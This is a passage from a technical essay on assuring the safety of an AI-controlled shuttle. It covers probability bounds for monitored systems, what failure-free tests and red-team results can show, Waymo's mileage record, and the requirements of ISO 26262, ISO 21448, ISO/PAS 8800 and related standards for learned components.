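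The 1 in 100 figure is the probability that the monitor contains a dangerous fault, not the fraction of demands on which it fails. If many teams of similar skill built a monitor for the same task by the same process, about 1% of those monitors would contain such a fault. An operator who installs one of them in 1,000 shuttles has 1,000 copies of the same design, so there is a 99% chance that none of the copies has a dangerous fault and a 1% chance that all of them do. If they all do, the fleet may be no safer than it would be without monitors.

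### What an assessor can claim

Assessors do not know $p_A$ and $p_B$, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If the policy fails often in tests, an assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, which would be a reason to doubt the monitor too.

Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the team was careless. If it was, $p_A$ is 1 in 100 and $p_B$ is 1 in 10. If it was not, both are zero. On average, $p_A$ is 1 in 1,000 and $p_B$ is 1 in 100, as before, but the average of their product is 10% × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the product of the averages.

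Littlewood and Rushby suggest putting all such shared doubts into one number, $C$, and assuming that the system always fails if they are justified:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C) \times P_A \times P_B$$

$P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's average estimates, assuming the shared doubts are unfounded. With 1 in 100,000 for $C$ and the same numbers as before for the channels, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Improving the channels would help little. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the system's failure probability would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of $C$. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 1 in 100,000 for claims about common causes of failure, however good the evidence appears.

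Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, requires no assumption about how the beliefs are related. An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 1 in 1,000 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below 1 in 100 can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000. The method multiplies the two probability bounds and adds the two doubts (5% and 10%). It gives no bound for the remaining 15% doubt, where the system could be much worse.

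The shuttle differs from a reactor in that its policy drives all the time, so engineers have to count dangerous commands per hour. For a monitor that watches a continuously operating system, the bound becomes

$$\text{rate of missed failures} \le M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}$$

where $F_A$ is the policy's failure rate, $P_{B1}$ is the probability that the monitor can miss a failure, and $M_1$ is the rate of failures due to anything the two share. Suppose the policy issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The product is 1 failure in 100,000 hours. If they share a lidar that misleads both once in 10,000 hours, $M_1$ adds 10 more.

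Shared parts can be hard to recognise, as an incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 showed. On a flight from Hong Kong to London, two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel pumping could no longer deliver its commands. A separate device measured the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded that device's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. This condition made the monitor's alarm depend on the state of the system it was monitoring. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers may have added it to avoid false alarms.

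They recommend monitoring a property taken from the safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe) rather than from the software's detailed requirements. On the A340, a check on how fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight.

### Needless interventions

A monitor can also be imperfect by intervening without cause. Littlewood and Rushby treat this as a second kind of failure with its own bound:

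$$\text{rate of needless interventions} \le M_2 + F_{B2} \times P_{B2}$$

$P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor can intervene needlessly at all, $F_{B2}$ is how often it does so if it can, and $M_2$ again covers shared parts. The policy's failure rate does not appear in this bound because the monitor can cause a needless stop even when the policy has not failed. A low policy failure rate therefore does not protect against needless stops, as it does against missed dangers, which require the policy to fail first.

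If needless interventions are harmful, the monitor also needs strong evidence that it will rarely make them. Littlewood and Rushby mention a value of 1 in a million for $P_{B2}$. If failure-free tests show that $F_{B2}$ is around 1 in 1,000, $P_{B2}$ could rise to about 1 in 1,000.

The shuttle's two-frame rule for dark objects falls well short of this. It caused 14 needless stops in 200 hours, so $P_{B2}$ is 1 and the rate is 0.07 per hour. If one needless stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision, as assumed earlier, the rule would cause 7 collisions in 100,000 hours. With a perfect lidar, the monitor's possible faults of omission would account for at most 1 collision in the same period.

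A monitor without faults can still intervene at the wrong moment if its rule does not match the event it is meant to detect. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data bus, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. When the monitor reset the bus, the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while. The monitor worked as specified, so a higher probability of perfection would not have helped.

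### Almost perfect monitors

An assessor who runs a monitor through many tests without a failure cannot tell whether it is perfect or fails extremely rarely. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) cite their earlier finding that, under the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with an assessor's initial beliefs, even an infinite number of successful tests does not increase confidence that the system is perfect.

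They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means that the monitor fails on a demand with a probability below some very small number $\varepsilon$. If $p_B$ is now the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon(1-p_B) + p_A \times p_B$$

The second term is the old bound. The first term covers a quasi-perfect monitor, which can still fail with probability up to $\varepsilon$. It is based on the pessimistic assumption that the policy fails on every demand where such a monitor fails. With $p_A$ at 1 in 1,000, $p_B$ at 1 in 100 and $\varepsilon$ at 1 in a million, the system fails on at most 1.1 demands in 100,000. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 10,000, the bound rises to about 11 in 100,000.

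The more often the monitor has to act, the smaller $\varepsilon$ should be. Zhao and colleagues consider a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, the monitor has a 99% chance of never failing in that time. A fleet of 100 shuttles that each meet ten obstacles a day for ten years would face 3.65 million demands, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 3 in a billion for the same 99% chance.

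### Whether a learned classifier can be "possibly perfect"

The automaton that keeps the shuttle from driving with an open door has eight cases, so an assessor could reasonably call it possibly perfect. That claim is harder to justify for a classifier that looks for pedestrians in camera images, because most of the learned monitors tested so far have made errors. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a channel that fails once in its assessment tests loses the claim of perfection and has to be replaced entirely. Retraining the classifier on the missed image doesn't restore the claim, because the new classifier comes from the same process that produced the faulty one.

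A learned component could be possibly perfect. For example, a small network could decide when to brake using only speed and distance as inputs, and engineers might prove that it never brakes too late for speeds and distances within a fixed range. However, the stopping-distance formula would do the same job with less work.

The main obstacle is recognizing objects such as pedestrians. Perfection in Littlewood and Rushby's sense only requires that critical failures never occur, so an image classifier could in principle be perfect, but an assessor would have little basis for giving this a useful probability. "Pedestrian" has no definition in pixels, so there is no statement to prove, and tests are weak evidence for perfection. Littlewood and Rushby also argue that how well a monitored property matches the real event varies from one demand to the next, so the match has a reliability instead of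 a probability of perfection. This applies directly to a classifier's label "pedestrian".

Engineers can still use the bound for the rest of the monitor if they treat the classifier as a sensor. Let $q$ be the probability that the classifier misses the obstacle on a random demand. The system fails only if the policy fails and either the monitor's rule is imperfect or the classifier misses the obstacle, so

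$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B + q$$

The last term is $q$ rather than $p_A \times q$ because the policy and the classifier may fail on the same obstacles. If the classifier misses one obstacle in 10,000, the bound is 11 in 100,000. The classifier accounts for 10 of those 11, so further proofs about the rule would hardly change the total.

### What clean test runs establish

Engineers can estimate $q$ and $p_A$ by testing. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

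$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

3,000 clean runs support a claim of about 1 failure in 1,000 runs. If one run fails, the engineers need about 4,700 runs to support the same claim. If they repair the fault, they have to start counting again with the new version.

Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 by testing the whole system would take 300,000 clean runs. With a possibly perfect monitor, 3,000 runs of the policy and a convincing analysis of the monitor, a small program, can support the same rate, though the claim then also depends on the analysis being correct.

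The runs must be independent and occur with the same probabilities as in service. The testers also need a reliable way to tell whether each run went well. Successive frames do not count as separate runs. The shuttle processes 3,000 frames in five minutes, but if it meets only one obstacle in that time, the engineers have tested one demand. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about reactors, where a demand is the whole sequence of events from the first departure from safe operation to the shutdown.

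If a system runs without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failures per hour is 3 divided by the number of hours it has run. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 100 million hours, similar to the strictest targets for random hardware failures in cars, would therefore take 300 million hours without a failure. Driving day and night, one vehicle would need 34,000 years and a fleet of 1,000 would need 34. Butler and Finelli say the test would need more than 100 million hours, which is the average time until such a system fails once. For a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than 1 in a billion, they calculate that testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

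Engineers cannot shorten this testing by extrapolating from how a program improves under repair. Butler and Finelli tried such an extrapolation with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. After the first repair, one program failed on 98% of inputs, and after the sixth on fewer than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the billion-to-one target after 23 repairs. But by then failures would be so rare that finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The trend is also a guess, because nobody can observe whether it holds at such low failure rates.

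IEC 61508, a general functional-safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Why red-team results are not failure rates

Because red teams choose cases that are likely to fail, the failure rate they measure can be far higher than the rate in service. Suppose the shuttle hits 1 in 100,000 ordinary obstacles and half the dark objects it meets in drizzle. If 90% of the red team's runs involve dark objects in drizzle, the shuttle hits the obstacle in about 45% of the runs. In service, where such objects make up 1 in 10,000 obstacles, it hits about 6 in 100,000 obstacles.

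Red-team runs can also underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the engineers repair the fault, and the shuttle then passes 3,000 red-team runs in a row. The 3/n rule would give a bound of 1 in 1,000. But one obstacle in 200 on the route is a thin chain, which the red team never tried and the shuttle hits every time. The failure rate in service is therefore at least five times the supposed bound.

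Statisticians can correct for deliberately chosen test cases by weighting each result by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of case $x$ in service and $q(x)$ is its probability in the tests. This works only if the engineers know both probabilities and the tests can produce every kind of case that occurs on the road. For the chain, $q(x)$ would be zero, so weighting could not account for it. Weighting also doesn't help against an adversary, because there is no stable $p(x)$.

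Red-teaming is an efficient test of a claim of perfection, though, because a single reproducible failure disproves it, however rare that failure would be in service.

### Driverless mileage

Driverless cars on public roads do meet cases as they occur in service. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars' death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. To estimate a rate of that size to within 20%, it would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and at that rate 96 people would die. With 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour, the first test would take about 12.5 years and the second about 400 years.

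Waymo has now almost reached the first figure. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Americans drive more than that in an average hour, if they drive 3 trillion miles a year.

However, the mileage does not meet Kalra and Paddock's condition, because it includes at least one fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was struck by another vehicle. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human statistics count deaths regardless of fault. With one fatal crash, the cars would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. At the more than 4 million miles a week that Waymo reports, they could reach that total in under a year if no other fatal crash occurred.

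The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers is already strong. They had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers on similar roads. This corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the human figure is right, even the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is less than a seventh of the human rate.

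Waymo calls the data a retrospective validation and says no perfect comparison with human drivers exists. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller difference, with 68% fewer crashes. The institute's president, David Harkey, said current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that aggregate figures can understate unusual cases.

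The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If a new version had driven all of those miles without a death, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Engineers can also use the older miles as evidence, but they need a reason to believe the update made nothing worse.

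Waymo has driven far too few hours to demonstrate a rate of one failure in 100 million hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, its total mileage amounts to about 11 million hours. Demonstrating that rate would take 300 million hours without a failure. That is 7.5 billion miles, or roughly 35 more years of driving at 4 million miles a week.

Even then, the mileage would reflect the safety of the whole car, not the monitor alone. Some critics quoted by Infobae argue that the comparison with ordinary cars mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Crash rates alone cannot show how much the monitor contributes, because a car with a good policy and a useless monitor could have the same record as one with a worse policy and a good monitor. To separate the two, Waymo would have to publish how often its validation layer rejected a trajectory and how many of those trajectories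 would have ended in a crash.

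## What ISO 26262 demands of a safety controller

No company can road-test a new brake controller for 300 million hours before selling it, so ISO 26262 relies on other evidence. Engineers analyse what a failure could do, use stricter methods where the risk is higher, calculate how often the hardware will fail, and have other people check their work. The example hazard in this section is the shuttle failing to brake for a person.

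### Rating the hazard

The engineers first define the item, which is the system they will apply the standard to. Here, the item is the shuttle's braking system, from the electronic brake request to the pressure at the wheels. The AI controller that sends the request is not part of the item.

To find hazards, they can check each function of the item against a list of guidewords, which describe ways it might go wrong. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) used seven guidewords in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, for the US Federal Transit Administration. For the shuttle's brakes, "loss of function" means no braking, "less than intended" means weak braking, and "when not requested" means a sudden stop that could throw standing passengers to the floor.

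Becker and colleagues applied the guidewords to 55 functions of nine driver-assistance systems for city buses and found 235 malfunctions that could lead to a hazard. A second method, which identifies commands that are unsafe in a given situation, produced 476. Many of the malfunctions and commands have the same effect on the vehicle, so the two lists were reduced to 18 hazards. One is that the bus moves with a passenger door open, which is the hazard the shuttle's door automaton addresses.

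Brakes that fail in an empty depot harm nobody, so engineers rate a hazard together with a situation. They use three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how well the people involved could avoid the harm. At C2, 90 to 99% of drivers could do so, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

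The standard has a table that turns the three ratings into an ASIL. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add the numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower or any rating is zero, the event gets no ASIL, and ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. For the shuttle, the ratings might be:

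| Malfunction and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking at 8 m/s with a person in the way, nobody at the controls | 3 | 4 | 3 | ASIL D |
| The same, with a trained driver who has a separate brake | 3 | 4 | 2 | ASIL C |
| Sudden full braking with standing passengers | 1 | 4 | 3 | ASIL B |
| No braking at walking pace in the depot, where staff are rarely in the way | 2 | 2 | 1 | QM |

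Removing the driver could raise a bus system's rating from ASIL C to ASIL D. Becker and colleagues rated none of the bus systems they studied above ASIL C, which they attribute partly to the trained driver. They warn that this result may not hold for self-driving buses.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also identifies controllability as a problem for vehicles without a crew, but it does not rule out rating it. Engineers have done so by considering what other road users could do. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017) describes an unmanned vehicle that normally stays on the hard shoulder. If it drifts slowly into moving traffic, other drivers can easily avoid it, so the event is rated C1 for controllability and gets only ASIL B. A pedestrian might jump out of the shuttle's way, but the shuttle's engineers have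 no grounds for claiming that nine out of ten would.

Exposure can be equally hard to judge. An average car rarely crosses a tram line, which might justify E2, but the shuttle crosses one on every trip. With S3 and C3, this difference raises the result from ASIL B to ASIL D. Becker and colleagues found no guidance in the 2018 edition for vehicles that repeat one route. A company could also lower the exposure rating artificially by describing a very specific situation, such as a person in dark clothes who steps out from the left in drizzle. To prevent this, the standard requires situations to be defined broadly enough.

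Both the ratings and the limit on acceptable risk involve judgement. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the standard's definition of unreasonable risk, which refers to "valid societal moral concepts" and contains no number. It adds that the car industry usually deals with hazards one at a time, until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. The combined risk from many such hazards could still be unreasonable.

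### The safety goal and the time available

Engineers write a safety goal for every hazardous event that has an ASIL, according to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020). For the shuttle, the goal might be that no fault in the braking system prevents it from braking for a person. This goal has ASIL D. After a fault, the shuttle must reach a safe state, which is standing still with the brakes on.

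The sudden stop needs its own safety goal, rated ASIL B, which is that the brakes must not apply full force without a request. The two goals limit each other, because a controller that braked at every doubtful signal would rarely fail to brake for a person but would often throw passengers to the floor.

A goal also needs a time limit. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. Suppose the shuttle's first brake circuit fails at the worst moment, just when the brakes should act. The person is then 9 metres away, which is the shuttle's 8-metre stopping distance plus the 1-metre margin. The interval is the 0.125 seconds the shuttle takes to use up the margin at 8 metres per second, because after that, braking at 4 metres per second squared can no longer prevent a collision.

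In that time, the controller has to detect the fault, switch to an equally strong second circuit and build up pressure there. If detection takes 0.02 seconds, switching 0.02 and building up pressure 0.08, the total is 0.12 seconds, which leaves 0.005 seconds to spare. If a slower pressure sensor took 0.05 seconds to reveal the fault, the shuttle would hit the person at about 1.3 metres per second. The engineers could choose a faster sensor or increase the margin to 2 metres. The larger margin would double the interval, but the shuttle would brake for more objects that it could have passed safely.

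They then turn the goal into requirements, first for functions and later for particular parts:

1. The controller compares the requested brake pressure with the measured pressure every 0.01 seconds.
2. If the two disagree in two successive readings, it switches to the second circuit.
3. The second circuit has its own power supply and valve.
4. The controller tests the second circuit each time the shuttle stands at a stop.

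Each requirement inherits ASIL D from the goal, unless the engineers split the ASIL between independent components. In a study of a lane-keeping system, NHTSA (2018) derived 47 functional requirements from 5 safety goals before anyone had chosen a processor or written any code. Engineers must be able to trace every requirement back to a goal and forward to a test.

### Hardware that fails at random

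Electronic parts wear out, and radiation can flip a bit in memory. Engineers can estimate how often this happens, so ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware failure rates. The unit is the FIT, which is one failure in a billion hours.

The first target concerns faults that violate the safety goal directly because no mechanism catches them. If $\lambda_{SR}$ is the failure rate of all safety-related hardware and $\lambda_{S}$ is the part of it due to such faults, the single-point fault metric is

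$$\text{SPFM} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{S}}{\lambda_{SR}}$$

The second target concerns latent faults, which do no harm until another fault occurs. A stuck valve in the shuttle's second brake circuit is one, because nobody notices it while the first circuit works. With $\lambda_{L}$ as the rate of faults that stay hidden, the latent fault metric is

$$\text{LFM} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{L}}{\lambda_{SR} - \lambda_{S}}$$

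The third figure is the average rate per hour, over the vehicle's lifetime, at which random hardware failures violate the goal. For ASIL D, engineers usually use a target of at least 99% for the single-point metric. The chip maker Renesas gives the other two targets as over 90% for latent faults and less than 10 FIT for the hourly rate. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published by In Compliance Magazine, gives the same 10 FIT, and 100 FIT for ASIL C. It also mentions an alternative in the standard that uses failure-rate classes.

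Texas Instruments (2021), for example, published these figures for the TCAN1167-Q1, a chip that connects a controller to a car's data network. Its safety-related failure rate is 19.08 FIT, of which 3.67 FIT would violate a safety goal directly. The single-point metric is therefore 1 − 3.67/19.08, or 80.8%. The latent fault metric is 90.4%.

By itself, the chip would meet the second and third targets but not the first. But the targets apply to the whole braking system, so the engineers can add a check outside the chip. Suppose they put a counter and a checksum in every message, and these detect 95% of the faults that the chip misses. The dangerous rate then falls to 0.18 FIT, and the single-point metric for this part of the system rises to 99.0%.

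A rate of 10 FIT is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles that each run 4,000 hours a year would have one in 25 years, on average. Engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts and the share of faults that the controller's checks detect, so its accuracy depends on both estimates. The rate covers only random hardware failures. The fleet could fail to brake for a person more often than once in 25 years, because the brakes may never receive a request or the software may contain an error.

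### Software without a failure rate

Software does not wear out. If the brake program mishandles a pressure reading of exactly zero, it does so every time, in all 1,000 shuttles. How often this happens depends on how often the reading is zero, and engineers who knew about the error would fix it instead of estimating its rate. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 26262 sets no failure-rate target for software. The standard instead lists development and verification methods, and which ones are selected depends on the ASIL.

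The standard marks each method as recommended, highly recommended or neither. At ASIL D, the highly recommended methods for checking a piece of software include inspection by other engineers, static analysis (examining the code without running it), tests derived from every requirement, and fault injection (introducing errors on purpose). Mathematical proof is only recommended. A company can use other methods, but it must justify them.

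Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. Suppose the program should apply the brakes if a request arrives, if the request signal is late, or if the door is open:

- Statement coverage needs only one test, in which the brakes apply.
- Branch coverage needs two, one with braking and one without.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which is highly recommended at ASIL D, needs four, because the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself.

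Suppose a programmer writes "and" instead of "or" between the late signal and the open door. A test with a request and a test with none of the three conditions give full branch coverage, but both would pass despite the mistake. MC/DC requires a test with only the door open, which fails because the brakes stay off. Testing all eight combinations would also find the error, but a decision with 20 conditions has more than a million combinations, and MC/DC needs only about 21 tests for it.

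Code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network. The network's code consists mainly of loops that multiply and add, and a handful of images can exercise every line and branch. Its behavior on other images depends on its parameters, which code coverage does not measure. Scholz and colleagues write that ISO 26262 still applies to the hardware and software on which a network runs, but does not address failures that come from inadequate data.

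Errors can also come from the engineers' tools. A faulty compiler can put an error into a correct program, and a faulty coverage tool can report that tests ran a line they never reached. Engineers therefore judge whether a fault in the tool could introduce or hide an error, and how likely they would be to notice. These two judgments determine the tool confidence level, from 1 to 3. If later tests would almost certainly expose a compiler's mistakes, the compiler is at level 1 and needs no further qualification. A coverage tool whose results nobody checks may be at level 3. If a level 3 tool is used for ASIL D, the engineers should validate it or use one developed to a safety standard instead.

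### The safety case and independent confirmation

Engineers test individual pieces of code first, then the complete controller, and then the shuttle. On a test track, they could disable the first brake circuit at 8 metres per second, with a dummy in the lane, and check whether the second acts within 0.125 seconds. They would repeat the test with a full load and a weak battery. Finally, they check on the complete vehicle whether the safety goals are sufficient, because a controller can meet every requirement and still leave a hazard unaddressed.

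All this goes into the safety case, with the development documents as evidence. For the shuttle, the argument runs from the hazard to the goal, then to the requirements, and from each requirement to the design and test results. A reviewer can challenge any part of it, for example by asking why the engineers assumed that the shuttle brakes at 4 metres per second squared when it also runs on wet roads.

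ISO 26262 requires three kinds of confirmation. Reviewers examine important documents, such as the hazard analysis. Auditors check whether the company followed its planned processes. Assessors then judge whether the item as a whole achieves functional safety. At ASIL D, the assessor can work for the same company but must be independent of the developing department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

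### What a certificate covers

None of these steps requires a certificate. NHTSA describes ISO 26262 as the car industry's voluntary standard. A company can apply it and have its own independent staff do the assessment. Many suppliers still pay an outside body for a certificate so that each customer doesn't have to examine the same evidence again.

A certificate for a development process confirms that the company has suitable procedures, not that any product is safe. A certificate for a component usually depends on assumptions, since the component's makers do not know which vehicle it will go into. For example, a processor's certificate may depend on a second chip monitoring the processor's clock. If the shuttle has no such chip, the certificate does not support the shuttle's safety case.

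A certificate with "AI" in its title can be just as narrow. In March 2026, the chip-design company Synopsys announced what it called the first product certificate for ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Suriyanarayanan (2026), writing for the company in *World First*, says the inspection body SGS TÜV Saar evaluated the product independently. Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026) reported the news in May, with much the same wording.

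The product is a circuit design that chip makers can build into their own chips. It implements MACsec, which protects messages on a vehicle's internal Ethernet network. It helps ensure that camera data reaches the driving computer unaltered and on time, which matters to an AI controller, as the frozen lidar showed. But it plays no part in deciding whether the shape in the image is a person or whether the shuttle should brake, so the certificate doesn't show that a driving policy in the same car is safe.

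An ASIL D claim may cover only systematic faults, meaning errors in design and development. Synopsys, for example, lists the same product as certified to ASIL B and claims ASIL D only for systematic faults. A customer who also needs ASIL D for random hardware faults would have to add further protection.

### Hazards without a malfunction

The shuttle can also hit a person when its brakes work perfectly but the AI controller never requests braking. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because it excludes nominal performance, even for systems that have their own performance standards, such as brakes and adaptive cruise control.

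ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles*, 2022) covers much of this gap. It applies to hazards from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits in a system's performance. If low sun prevents the shuttle's camera from detecting a person, the sun is a triggering condition in the standard's terms. Engineers search for such conditions, change the design or restrict the operational design domain, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers a policy that drives into a flood with every sensor intact.

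ISO 21448 uses acceptance criteria instead of ASILs, as Scholz and colleagues note. The company must therefore argue for its own limit, for example that the shuttle should injure fewer people per kilometre than buses with drivers. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for learned components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. The guidance covers collecting and checking training data, verifying the trained model, monitoring it in operation, and the argument that connects this evidence to vehicle safety. For the camera in low sun, the engineers would have to state how many such scenes the training data contained and explain how they know that these were enough.

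*ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), an article in Embedded Computing Design by the safety architect Sandeep Kumar Bomthapalli, describes two further demands. Developers must define the conditions in which the learned component works safely and show that the vehicle enforces them while driving. They must also provide evidence that the component behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions. Bomthapalli says a new document is needed because ISO 26262 assumes deterministic software, but a trained network can also give the same output each time it receives the same input. The greater difficulty is that nobody has specified the right output for every image.

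This difficulty is smaller when engineers can measure the right answer. Scholz and colleagues replace an electric motor's rotor position sensor with a neural network that estimates the position from currents and voltages. On a test bench, engineers can compare each estimate with the true angle and set a tolerance. The network runs on a processor suitable for ASIL D. This is evidence that the chip calculates correctly, but not that the estimate is accurate.

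### AI in safety functions

ISO 26262 is based on IEC 61508, a general standard that applies to equipment such as chemical plants and industrial robots. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4 instead of ASILs. Neither standard was written for learned software, so ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which has the same text, notes that some functional-safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

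The report sorts AI by its use. The right-hand column gives possible examples from the shuttle:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, can make decisions automatically | A network that detects people and triggers the emergency brake |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, makes no such decisions | A network that helps to diagnose a worn brake sensor |
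| B1 | Used only in development, but the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A model that writes part of the braking program |
| B2 | Used only in development, and the function makes no such decisions | A model that helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The driving policy, whose mistakes determine how often the emergency brake must act |
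| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A voice assistant on a separate computer |

It also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology to existing safety standards. Class II needs additional requirements and methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody knew of sufficient methods when the report appeared. Deep neural networks are more likely to be in Class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them can be in Class I.

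The two scales together determine what engineers can do. At level D, the AI cannot affect safety, so they can apply existing standards whatever its class. At the other levels, Class II technology needs suitable extra requirements, and the report gives no way to reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III. A network that triggers the emergency brake is therefore acceptable only if its developers can show that it belongs in Class I or II. Except at level D, the classification also assumes that learning stops before the system goes into service. If the shuttle's network kept learning from each day's passengers, an assessment of the original version would soon no longer apply.

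Unlike a technical report, which can only inform, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is intended to set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry by the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as covering AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The second category would include a simple emergency brake around the shuttle's learned policy.

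UL 4600 applies to autonomous products, including those with AI, and its users have to argue in a safety case that the whole product is safe without a human driver to correct it. *Risk Management Core* notes that UL 4600 deals with risk assessment explicitly, whereas ISO 26262 leaves much of it implicit in the ASIL. UL 4600 sets no limit on the number of crashes and does not prescribe a technology. This lets a developer use new kinds of evidence, but makes the result depend heavily on how critically the assessor examines the argument.

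### The standards in late 2026

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as the expected date for the third edition, with updates for AI. That date still looks possible. National standards bodies have from 14 October 2026 until early January 2027 to vote on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as tool confidence. ISO also opened the ballot on Part 10, the guidelines, on 14 October. The draft of Part 8 still excludes nominal performance.

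The second edition of ISO 21448 is further away. ISO has been studying a working draft since 3 July 2026, and the 2022 edition remains in force.

IEC 61508 is closer to a new edition. Voting on the third edition of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. Part 1 clarifies how AI fits into its scope but mostly refers to outside guidance for the details. It also adds independence requirements for the people who check safety work. In Part 3, on software, IEC has moved the guidance on data-driven systems to a separate annex.

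ISO/IEC TR 5469 is current (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, 2024), but the series intended to follow it is unfinished. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. For now, developers who want to put a neural network inside a safety function can use TR 5469's classification but have to work out and defend the additional requirements themselves.

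## Where a hardened monitor falls short, and what would close the gap

Suppose the shuttle's engineers have completed ten hardening cycles. The monitor now brakes for the black bin, a sensor in the door seal detects trapped straps, and the diagnostic port is no longer connected to the brakes. All 400 regression tests pass. An assessor applying ISO 26262 could use these results as test evidence, but she would also ask for things that a hardening loop does not produce.

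| Demand | What the engineers have after hardening | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements traced to hazards | A rule for each attack that succeeded | A hazard analysis, with every rule and test linked to a hazard |
| Development evidence | Code and thresholds changed after each failure | Written requirements, reviews and coverage tests for the rules, and evidence about data for any learned part |
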